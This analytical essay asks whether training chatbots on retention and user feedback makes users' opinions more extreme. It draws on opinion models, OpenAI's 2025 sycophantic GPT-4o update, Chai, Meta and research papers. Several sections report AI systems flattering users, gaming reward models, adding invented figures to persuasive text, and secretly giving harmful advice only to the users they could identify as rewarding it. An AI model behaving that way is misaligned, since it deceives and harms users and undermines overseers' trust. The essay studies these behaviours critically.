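An *overshoot* is a reply that takes the user's own view and states it in a more extreme form. Put opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, and suppose people are most likely to return after a reply that lies a distance δ further from the centre than their own opinion. The chatbot then pulls each user outwards at a constant speed of kδ. If the user also feels a pull of strength κ towards the average opinion m of the people they know, the opinion changes at the rate

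$$\frac{dx}{dt}=k\,\delta\,\operatorname{sign}(x)-\kappa\,(x-m)$$

Here sign(x) is 1 for positive opinions and −1 for negative ones. With k at 0.5 and δ at 0.2, the outward speed is 0.1. The table shows what happens to two groups that start at −0.3 and 0.3. In the connected populations, everybody hears everybody else and κ is 1.

| Population | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups with no contact | they reach −1 and 1 after 7 units of time |
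| Connected, with equal numbers on each side | they settle at −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Connected, 60% on the positive side and 40% on the negative | everyone reaches 1 after about 12 units of time |

Separate groups become both more extreme and more polarised. People within each group agree, so they don't hold each other back, and the chatbot carries them to the ends of the scale. (The time of 7 units assumes that replies can go past the end of the scale. If the chatbot can't express anything beyond 1, the upper group reaches 0.8 after 5 units, slows down, and is at about 0.93 after 7.)

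With equal numbers and full contact, the two groups instead move inwards and stop at a distance of kδ/κ from the centre, where the chatbot's outward push equals the pull of their peers. Without the chatbot they would have merged at 0, so it preserves some disagreement, but people still end up less extreme than they started. If the chatbot also took up half of the time they spend with others, reducing κ to 0.5, the groups would stop at ±0.2.

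This balance holds only when the two sides are equal. When 60 per cent of people are on the positive side, the chatbot pushes more people up than down, and the average rises. After about 3.4 units of time, the minority crosses the centre. The chatbot then pushes everyone in the same direction, and contact between users no longer restrains the movement. Everyone ends up at the positive extreme, even though the chatbot has no built-in bias towards it.

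So the same tendency to overshoot can divide a population, make it more moderate or move all of it to one extreme, depending on who talks to whom. The calculation is no evidence that people actually return most often after an overshoot.

### Why some recommender models end in extremes

Some models derive extremes from a recommender that tries only to increase clicks. Their result depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one user and a news service on a scale from −1 to 1. Every article has a position of either −1 or 1, and a user with opinion o clicks on an article with position a with probability

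$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,o\,a$$

A user with an opinion of 0.2 clicks on positive articles 60 per cent of the time and on negative ones 40 per cent of the time, so the service learns to show mostly positive ones. Each article moves the user's opinion slightly towards its own position, while the user's original opinion pulls it back. If these two influences are equally strong and the user sees only positive articles, the opinion settles at 0.6 and the click rate rises to 80 per cent. Rossi and colleagues conclude that personalised recommendations favour more extreme opinions, which in turn increase clicks.

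This service has no moderate articles to match a moderate user, but adding some would not alone change the result. Under the same formula, a user at 0.2 would click an article at 0.2 only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an article at 1. The formula multiplies the two positions, so anyone off the centre is most likely to click the most extreme article on their own side. If clicks instead became less likely as the distance between the two positions grew, the user at 0.2 would be most likely to click the article at 0.2.

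De Pasquale and colleagues give a simpler example on a scale from 0 to 1. Their recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If each item moves users a tenth of the way towards it, two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.88 apart after twenty rounds. The display rule builds in a very large overshoot. In simulations with 100 users, mixing in random content reduced polarisation but also reduced engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues assumed that engagement depends only on agreement, but they point out that real people sometimes engage with content that offends or enrages them.

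In Rossi's model, extreme users click more than moderate ones, so the service benefits from making users more extreme. The calculations for mirroring and overshoot leave out this incentive. It could also apply to a chatbot, even if mirroring were always the best reply for securing the next visit. If people with extreme opinions came back more often, training a chatbot to increase visits over several months would reward replies that made users more extreme, despite making the next visit less likely. Training it only on the next visit would not reward those replies.

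### When heavy users count for more

Retention counts the people who return, whereas engagement counts what they do. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the company's goal as helping people do what they came for, rather than maximising time spent or clicks. The company also looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. The daily measure gives more weight to frequent users, since someone who comes only on Mondays is counted on one day in seven, but it doesn't count how many messages each user sends in a day.

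The choice of measure can determine the best shared position. In the same evenly spread population, with ε at 0.2, if each person above 0.8 sends ten times as many messages as each person below it, that 20 per cent of the population sends 71 per cent of the messages.

| Chatbot's position | Users retained | Messages retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 79% |
| 1 | 20% | 71% |

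A company that counted returning users would have no reason to prefer position 0.8 to position 0.5, but one that counted messages would strongly prefer 0.8. It would even choose position 1 over the centre, although position 1 retains only half as many users. Maximising engagement can therefore move the chatbot's shared position towards an extreme minority if that minority is unusually active. If the heavy users were moderates, it would move the chatbot towards the centre.

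If the model tailors its replies fully to each user, counting a user ten times doesn't change the best reply for that user, because it only multiplies their own term in the sum. The choice of measure still matters if the replies that produce the most messages, such as those that start a quarrel, differ from those that bring people back. Heavy users can also have more influence on training if the company draws its training data in proportion to messages, because the model that all users share then learns mostly from a few of them.

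### How shared weights learn to agree with each user

A chatbot typically uses the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, for all its users, but it can still take different positions with different users. The weights determine how a reply depends on the conversation, and the conversation often reveals what the user thinks. A single rule such as "agree with this user" therefore produces opposing statements for users with opposing views.

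Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can strengthen such a rule. They study a common method in which people compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is then trained to produce replies with higher predicted reward. In the idealised version, a reply y to a prompt x has probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

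where π_base is the model before this training, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the training. If every reply that agrees with the user earns Δ more reward than every reply that disagrees, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ).

Suppose one user writes that taxes should rise and another that they should fall, and the original model agrees with each of them 40 per cent of the time. If βΔ is 1, training raises this to 64 per cent for both. The model has not moved towards either side, and an average over the two conversations would show no political change. Shapira and colleagues note more generally that the preference for agreement can hold for opposite stances on the same topic, even when the training data cover both sides.

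The effect is small when the original model almost always gives the same answer. If it agrees with a false statement only 1 per cent of the time, the same training raises this to 2.7 per cent. Training may increase agreement more on political and moral questions than on simple factual ones, because a model can more easily argue for either side.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they compared the scores that public reward models gave to 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and picked the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

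So rewards favoured correction in most cases, and training on human preferences does not inevitably produce agreement. The tests used factual errors and raters' judgements, so they show how a model can learn to mirror users but not whether mirroring brings them back.

A model can treat a small minority of users differently even though everyone shares the same weights. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained one model on simulated feedback in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to identify those users from the context and gave harmful advice only to them.

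### What one would need to measure

Three quantities decide which of these calculations, if any, describes a real chatbot.

- **Where return peaks.** A company could randomly vary how far replies lie from users' stated opinions and record who comes back after thirty days. A peak at zero would favour mirroring, and a peak further out would favour overshoot. The company would also need separate results for moderate and extreme users, to see whether it gains by turning one into the other. With a million users in each group and a retention rate near 40 per cent, the typical random error in each group's rate is about 0.05 percentage points. With 500 users it is about 2.2 points, so outside researchers could easily miss an effect that a company would see.

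- **Whether replies are individual.** This requires asking the same question on behalf of users with different views, since a neutral question would miss a rule that depends on the user. There are signs that personal information matters. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) finds that profiles stored in a chatbot's memory are associated with more agreement. In debates, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) finds that even minimal demographic information makes models considerably more open to the user's opinion. But a chatbot could fit its tone to each user and still hold a shared position on abortion or immigration, so researchers would have to test each topic separately.

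- **Whether users can leave.** If people have to use a chatbot, for example because their employer provides no other, retention is the same whatever it says and gives it no reason to take any position. If they can leave, perhaps for a rival with different politics, its remaining users are no longer a fair sample of the population. In the two-camp example, a chatbot at 0.2 keeps 47 per cent of people, and 86 per cent of those belong to the lower camp. The average opinion among its users is 0.13, compared with 0.5 in the population, although nobody has changed their mind. De Pasquale and colleagues show how this can build on itself. In their simulation of 1,000 users, two groups start at almost equal size, the recommender serves one slightly better, and newcomers resemble the users who are already there. The other group shrinks to a small minority. A study that only compared a chatbot's users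 with the general public could mistake this sorting for persuasion, so researchers would need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

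## Two chatbots tuned on user behaviour: Chai in 2023 and ChatGPT in April 2025

Companies already test which chatbot replies bring people back, and two cases are unusually well documented. In 2023 Chai Research, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, published the results of tuning a chatbot on its users' behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained with more weight on user feedback, then withdrew it within days. These cases show what companies reward in practice and, for OpenAI, how the chatbot changed as a result. They cannot settle whether tuning for retention makes users' opinions more extreme, because neither company reported its users' political opinions before and after.

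### Chai's labels

The characters on Chai act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. To make them more engaging, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They used a version trained further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had led to bland replies. They then needed a way to tell good replies from bad ones. Paying people to judge replies is slow and expensive, so they used what Chai's users did after each one:

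- If the user wrote back, the reply counted as engaging. (In a later version, the user had to send at least two more messages.)
- If the user pressed the button for a new reply, the old one counted as a failure.
- The app also asked users to rate 5 per cent of replies, from one to four stars.

A second, smaller language model, called the reward model, learned to predict these reactions from the recent conversation. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

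Filtering does not change the chatbot's weights, which limits how far it can shift the chatbot's behaviour. It can make a common kind of reply dominant, but it can hardly create a new kind. Suppose the reward model always prefers one kind of reply, so that users see it whenever it appears in at least one of four drafts. If that kind makes up 1 per cent of the drafts, users will see it 3.9 per cent of the time. If it makes up 40 per cent, they will see it 87 per cent of the time.

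### What kept Chai's users

Irvine and colleagues tested the filter with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare the results. In their abstract, they report that conversations became up to 70 per cent longer and retention rose by more than 30 per cent. But the largest gain in length in their detailed results is 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. All these figures are relative to a chatbot without the filter. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have used the app on the thirtieth day, a 30 per cent increase means 13 did.

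The retention test used groups of at least 10,000 new users and followed them for thirty days. It compared three reward models, each trained to predict a different reaction:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

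The filter that produced the longest conversations raised retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. But the second filter barely lengthened conversations and still raised retention about twice as much as the first. A company tuning its chatbot for longer conversations would therefore have chosen a different filter from one tuning for retention. Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what the winning replies had in common.

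The star ratings suggest that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the best ones. Users gave four stars in 84 per cent of ratings. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2 per cent, within the margin of error, while models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9 to 10 per cent. This loosely resembles the confidence bound in opinion models, where an opinion only has to be close enough to someone's own to influence them, but nobody knows whether users' stars were related to their opinions.

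Adding one second of delay to replies also shortened conversations by 3 per cent, so content was not the only influence on use. But in the opinion models, a source can win or lose followers only through its position and theirs. A company with many other ways to keep its users may have little need to adjust its chatbot's position.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure users' opinions or the positions that the characters took. The filter may have favoured agreement, flirtation, suspense or just fewer mistakes. Because the reward model took the recent conversation as input, it could also favour different replies for different people, so a gain in retention is not evidence of a shared position.

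### How OpenAI made the April update

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company makes such updates by taking a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and training it on ideal replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give replies that score well on several reward signals. These signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models), and whether users like it.

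In April OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory, the information kept from a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

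An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings make up 30 per cent of the reward, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up 50 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Training starts to favour flattery once their share passes 40 per cent.

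Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Such tests can measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand felt that it was "slightly off". None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

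The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Version HH, and where the accounts differ

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, engineers made many candidate updates and narrowed them to a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

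This makes HH the closest real case to the calculation in which a company picks whichever replies keep the most users. But by these accounts, user feedback shaped the replies, and how often users came back then helped the company choose between finished versions. Retention was therefore not necessarily a reward during training.

The reporting adds to OpenAI's account on some points and conflicts with it on others:

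| Point | OpenAI's account | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before release | Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
| Cause | Several changes that tipped the balance together | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
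| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | A March version called GG, which was also sycophantic |

The two accounts of the warnings may be compatible if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a test result. If the employees are right, some staff had identified the problem before release. A post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the reporters' account of the restored version. He wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which include GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

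A separate Wall Street Journal investigation suggests that the effect on use was large and began before HH. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that training on user feedback significantly raised the number of daily ChatGPT users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". The full article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reports that millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on those choices.

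Early versions of GPT-4o with heavy training of this kind improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' replies. Users evidently liked something about these versions other than greater ability, though it may not have been only flattery. Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

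### What the update moved towards

OpenAI says that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The model therefore encouraged different things in different users, because it agreed with each of them. None of these accounts describes a shift towards one political position.

The system prompt may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what appeared to be the update's hidden instructions, which told the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". OpenAI did not confirm the wording in its own accounts. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

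In the terms of the retention calculations, the updated ChatGPT gave individual replies, which seem to have included both mirroring and overshoot. A reply that repeats a user's doubt mirrors the user, while one that fuels the user's anger overshoots. OpenAI wrote more about moods and decisions than about political views, and did not report how common each kind of reply was.

The lack of a political direction is also an inference from what people complained about and how the training worked. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters published a comparison of the model's political answers before and after the update, so a slight shift to the left or right could have gone unnoticed amid the flattery.

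In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It planned to let users choose from several personalities and adjust the model's behaviour through feedback. Tone is not political opinion, but the same reasoning applies to a shared position that has to suit everybody.

### What stopped it

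Users of HH complained almost immediately, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday its product teams met in an improvised war room to find the cause. The model also broke the company's own Model Spec, which, as Fortune pointed out, says that the assistant should not flatter users or always agree with them.

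The opinion models do not include public complaints, staff judgement or concern for the company's reputation. A follower in these models who dislikes a source can only ignore it or leave for another, and no engineer can decide that the source's position is wrong. Predictions based on the models therefore omit what led OpenAI to reverse the best-known case, the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

The retention figures would probably not have led OpenAI to reverse it, since they favoured HH. An A/B test can be positive even if some users strongly object. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people would normally return the next day. If a new version wins 40 more and drives 20 away, the test shows a gain of 5 per cent. The test gives those 20 the same weight as any other 20 users, but they can do far more damage if they post their conversations online.

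Retention might still have fallen later if users had tired of the flattery. OpenAI hinted at this when it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. HH was public for only a few days, so nobody can tell whether its users would have stayed for months.

Complaints are also an unreliable safeguard. GG was sycophantic too, but it became the default again, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August. Over roughly this period, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although these cases do not show what caused the crises. A gradual change in how a chatbot discusses politics with each user in private would be much harder to notice than absurd flattery, which is easy to recognise and mock.

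User complaints can also push a company to make its chatbot more agreeable. GPT-5, which OpenAI introduced in August, validated users less, and some of them found it cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure does not measure demand for an agreeable chatbot, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and newer models had their own warmth settings.

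### Retention and user feedback since the rollback

OpenAI kept using both. It says it adjusted its training so that feedback would not have too much influence. But in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff of severe competition and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach.

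In January 2026 OpenAI announced tests of advertising in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Like OpenAI's 2025 description of ChatGPT's goals, this rules out optimising for time spent but not for retention. A spokesperson had told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users come back because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

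Critics doubted the promise went far enough. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* describes an essay by Zoë Hitzig, who had just left the company. She wrote that OpenAI was reportedly already optimising for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. The essay relied on press reports for this, so it adds little independent evidence. The commercial pressure is better documented. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the loss of subscribers remained a challenge.

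The fullest public account of tuning a chatbot for engagement comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the company trained the chatbot with a reward model based mainly on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. A seven-day A/B test then compared the new version with the current one. The company used two measures:

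- *Engagement breadth* is how often people use the characters during the week. It is close to a short-term measure of retention.
- *Engagement depth* is the average amount of use among people who use them at all.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Some of the gains had little to do with what the characters said. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7 per cent. In the next version, characters also sent images unprompted, and this change and other improvements together raised breadth by another 2.1 per cent.

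Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and whether they kept writing, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters thanked them or wished them good night, so a model trained on thumbs learned to favour flattery. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, which trained the model to favour long answers. Meta therefore used these signals only to help select example replies for training.

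The twelfth version was over-optimised for reward. The reward model trained on user conversations rated its replies above those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, but in the A/B test breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta has since treated any preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning. Its tests of user behaviour exposed the problem, whereas OpenAI's tests made HH look like a success.

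As engagement with Meta's characters rose, the share of their replies with positive sentiment grew from about 45 to 60 per cent, and preachy replies became less common. Nie and colleagues report no measure of political opinion, but they do report that the model became much better at staying in character, with violations of a character's instructions falling from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent. Because users write many of these characters, the same model has to play many different personalities, which is hard to describe as movement towards a shared position.

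*SAGE* (2026) describes how a smaller company, Slingshot AI, uses retention even more directly to tune Ash, its chatbot for mental health support. In each cycle, an automated process analyses recent conversations and generates new system prompts, and an A/B test compares them. The primary measure is the share of users who return the next day. The company prefers this measure to clinical questionnaires because the app records it automatically. It argues that the measure is an adequate substitute because people who use Ash more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. But people who are improving may be more willing to keep using Ash, so the correlation does not guarantee that a prompt that brings users back will also help them.

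In these four cases, retention or engagement acts mainly as a test that chooses between versions, while other signals or processes shape the versions themselves:

| Chatbot | What shapes the replies | What users' behaviour decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | Predicted reactions to each reply | Which filter keeps the most users after 30 days |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Several rewards, including thumbs | Which candidate users prefer and return to daily |
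| Meta's characters | Annotators' choices and some user reactions | Which version people use more in a week |
| Ash | Automatic changes to the system prompt | Which prompt brings most users back the next day |

Engineers can only choose among the versions they test, so retention data cannot lead them to pick a politically extreme one if none of the candidates is extreme. Small differences could still add up over many rounds, as the engagement gains did at Meta.

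The length of the test also matters. A test that lasts a day or a week would mostly miss any long-run gain from making users more extreme, because opinions, and then habits, take time to change. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would heavily weight users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce the reward for flattery that users soon tire of, but a longer horizon would also start to reward any change in users that keeps them coming back.

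## Language models trained on simulated audiences

None of the companies that tuned chatbots on real users published how their models' political answers changed. Researchers who train a model on simulated users can measure such changes, because they decide what the users reward and can test the model before and after training. Two experiments resemble the two cases in the retention calculations. In one, a single message has to please a whole audience, as a shared position does, while in the other, each reply has to please only the user who receives it.

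### Twenty voters and two campaign statements

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for customers, votes and likes. In the election task, the model read a US congressional candidate's biography and wrote a one-paragraph campaign speech. Its instructions were to make the speech as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography.

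The model wrote two versions of each candidate's speech, and twenty simulated voters each chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all the voters, using short character descriptions. El and Zou print two of these descriptions, both of film characters (Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*). The model writing the speeches received no description of the voters.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways:

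- *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the version that most voters chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and makes the model more likely to produce such text. It discards the losing version.
- *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict the comments that all twenty voters made about the two versions.

Majority selection magnifies weak preferences that many voters share. Suppose a phrase gives a speech a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 20 independent votes. The speech then wins about 70 per cent of the contests that don't end in a tie. A speech with a phrase that delights eight voters but puts off the other twelve always loses.

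### What the models gained and what changed

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 candidates who were not in the training data. They compared each trained model with its untrained version, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean training had made no difference. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the speeches for populist wording and for figures that did not appear in the biography. El and Zou call the added figures disinformation.

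| Model | Win rate against untrained version | Speeches with populist wording | Speeches with added figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

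El and Zou's abstract reports a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. The vote gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, but the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. In the Llama run, disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent and populist rhetoric by 8.5 per cent. El and Zou kept this combination of results in the abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

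The relative increases also sound larger than the changes they describe. Qwen's 12.5 per cent rise in populist wording is 3.3 percentage points, or about 34 more speeches out of 1,024. Its 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation is about 13 more speeches.

Changes this small could partly be chance. El and Zou ran each check three times, but this shows only how consistently GPT-4o judges the speeches, not how much the speeches would vary if the models wrote them again. A second series of experiments gives a rough idea of that variation. It described voters only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The untrained models know nothing about the voters, so their results should be the same in both series. But untrained Llama used populist wording in 23.0 per cent of speeches in the first series and 20.9 per cent in the second, a larger gap than either of Llama's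 increases in the table.

The direction of the change is more convincing than its size. Populist wording rose with both models, both training methods and both audiences, and with the second audience it rose by a relative 14 to 25 per cent. Added figures in speeches became neither more nor less common on average with the second audience, even though the models' win rates rose by 4.0 to 7.1 points. El and Zou suggest that populist language appeals to people of all backgrounds, while invented figures may appeal only to particular characters. Alternatively, GPT-4o mini, which played both audiences, may favour populist language whatever character it is playing.

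### More likes with fewer invented figures

In the social media task, the models wrote posts about news articles, and simulated users chose which of two posts to like. Qwen's win rate rose to 57.5 per cent with text feedback, while the share of its posts with added figures rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In their abstract, El and Zou report the latter rise as a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation. In one example, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

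Training had the opposite effect on Llama. The untrained version added figures to 7.8 per cent of posts, compared with 6.6 per cent after rejection fine-tuning and 5.5 per cent after text feedback. The trained versions still won more likes, with win rates of 52.8 and 52.4 per cent respectively. With the second audience, the share of posts with added figures fell from 5.9 per cent to 4.4 and 5.7 per cent, and the win rates were higher, at 55.1 and 55.8 per cent.

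The last of these decreases is too small to mean much, but Llama's results show that a model can win more approval without inventing more. What a model learns depends partly on how it behaved before training. Even after its large relative increase, Qwen added figures less often than Llama did.

### Populist wording and extreme positions

GPT-4o labelled a speech populist if it used charged language such as "take back", "fight for the people" or "the system is broken". Human annotators agreed with its labels on 18 of 20 examples. But the labels do not measure how far a candidate's views are from the centre. A centrist who promises to take back city hall from lobbyists would be labelled populist, while a candidate who calmly proposes abolishing income tax would not.

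Before training, Qwen or Llama (El and Zou do not specify which) wrote a speech describing one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it wrote that the same candidate was running against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second speech names an enemy and could make readers more hostile to the other side, which is one reason El and Zou give for treating populism as harmful. They did not test its effect on readers, and it is unclear from the wording whether the candidate's policies changed.

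The models also had little freedom to change a candidate's position, because the biography largely determined it, whereas the influencer in Helfmann and colleagues' simulation could move across the whole opinion space. A model that must speak for a conservative in one speech and a progressive in the next has no single position that could drift.

Even if the model could choose the position, this contest would not necessarily reward an extreme one. If voters pick the speech closer to their own opinion, the speech closer to the median voter wins. In the two-camp population from the retention calculations, a speech at 0.5 would beat one at 0.2 with 55 per cent of the vote. But a chatbot keeps far more users at 0.2 than at 0.5, because users can leave if its position is too far from theirs, whereas voters must choose one of the two speeches.

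The only test with real people concerned sales. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one written after. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can predict what persuades real ones, at least on average. It does not show that real voters prefer the populist speeches, and El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims.

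### When each user judges their own reply

Williams and colleagues posted their study in November 2024, five months before OpenAI's sycophantic update and almost a year before *Moloch's Bargain*. The model that gave harmful advice only to the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it was trained in their simulated therapy conversations. In a separate experiment, they trained a chatbot on political questions.

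Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,200 opening messages for each of four groups: liberals, conservatives, socialists and supporters of the alt-right. The messages contained hints about the user's politics. In one, the user worried that schools were rushing to buy technology and neglecting handwriting and mental arithmetic. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote a single reply to each message. A second copy of the same model then predicted how the user would rate the reply from 1 to 10.

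The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

The chatbot often agreed with users' politics even before training, and it agreed more afterwards, including with the most extreme views. The same model learned to support socialists in some conversations and the alt-right in others.

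But Williams and colleagues built the reward for agreement into the experiment. They told the rating-prediction model that each user "will prefer responses which align with their ideology". The result shows that a chatbot can learn to mirror users who reward agreement, but not that real users reward it.

It also doesn't show whether the chatbot went further than its users. The researchers' measure of political agreement ran from neutral replies to uncritical support, so a reply that matched the user's view and one that went beyond it could both get the top score. Telling them apart would require placing the user's message and the chatbot's reply on the same opinion scale.

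### How the chatbot told users apart

A political question often reveals the user's leaning, but the therapy experiments show that a model can use much weaker clues. In one version, half the users rewarded harmful advice and half did not, and their profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for the first half and blue for the second. The model learned to give harmful advice only to users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the profiles described the users who rewarded harmful advice as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more cautious at first.

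In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation continued. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with users who rewarded them and in 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Replies tailored to one group can therefore reach users in the other if the model misclassifies them.

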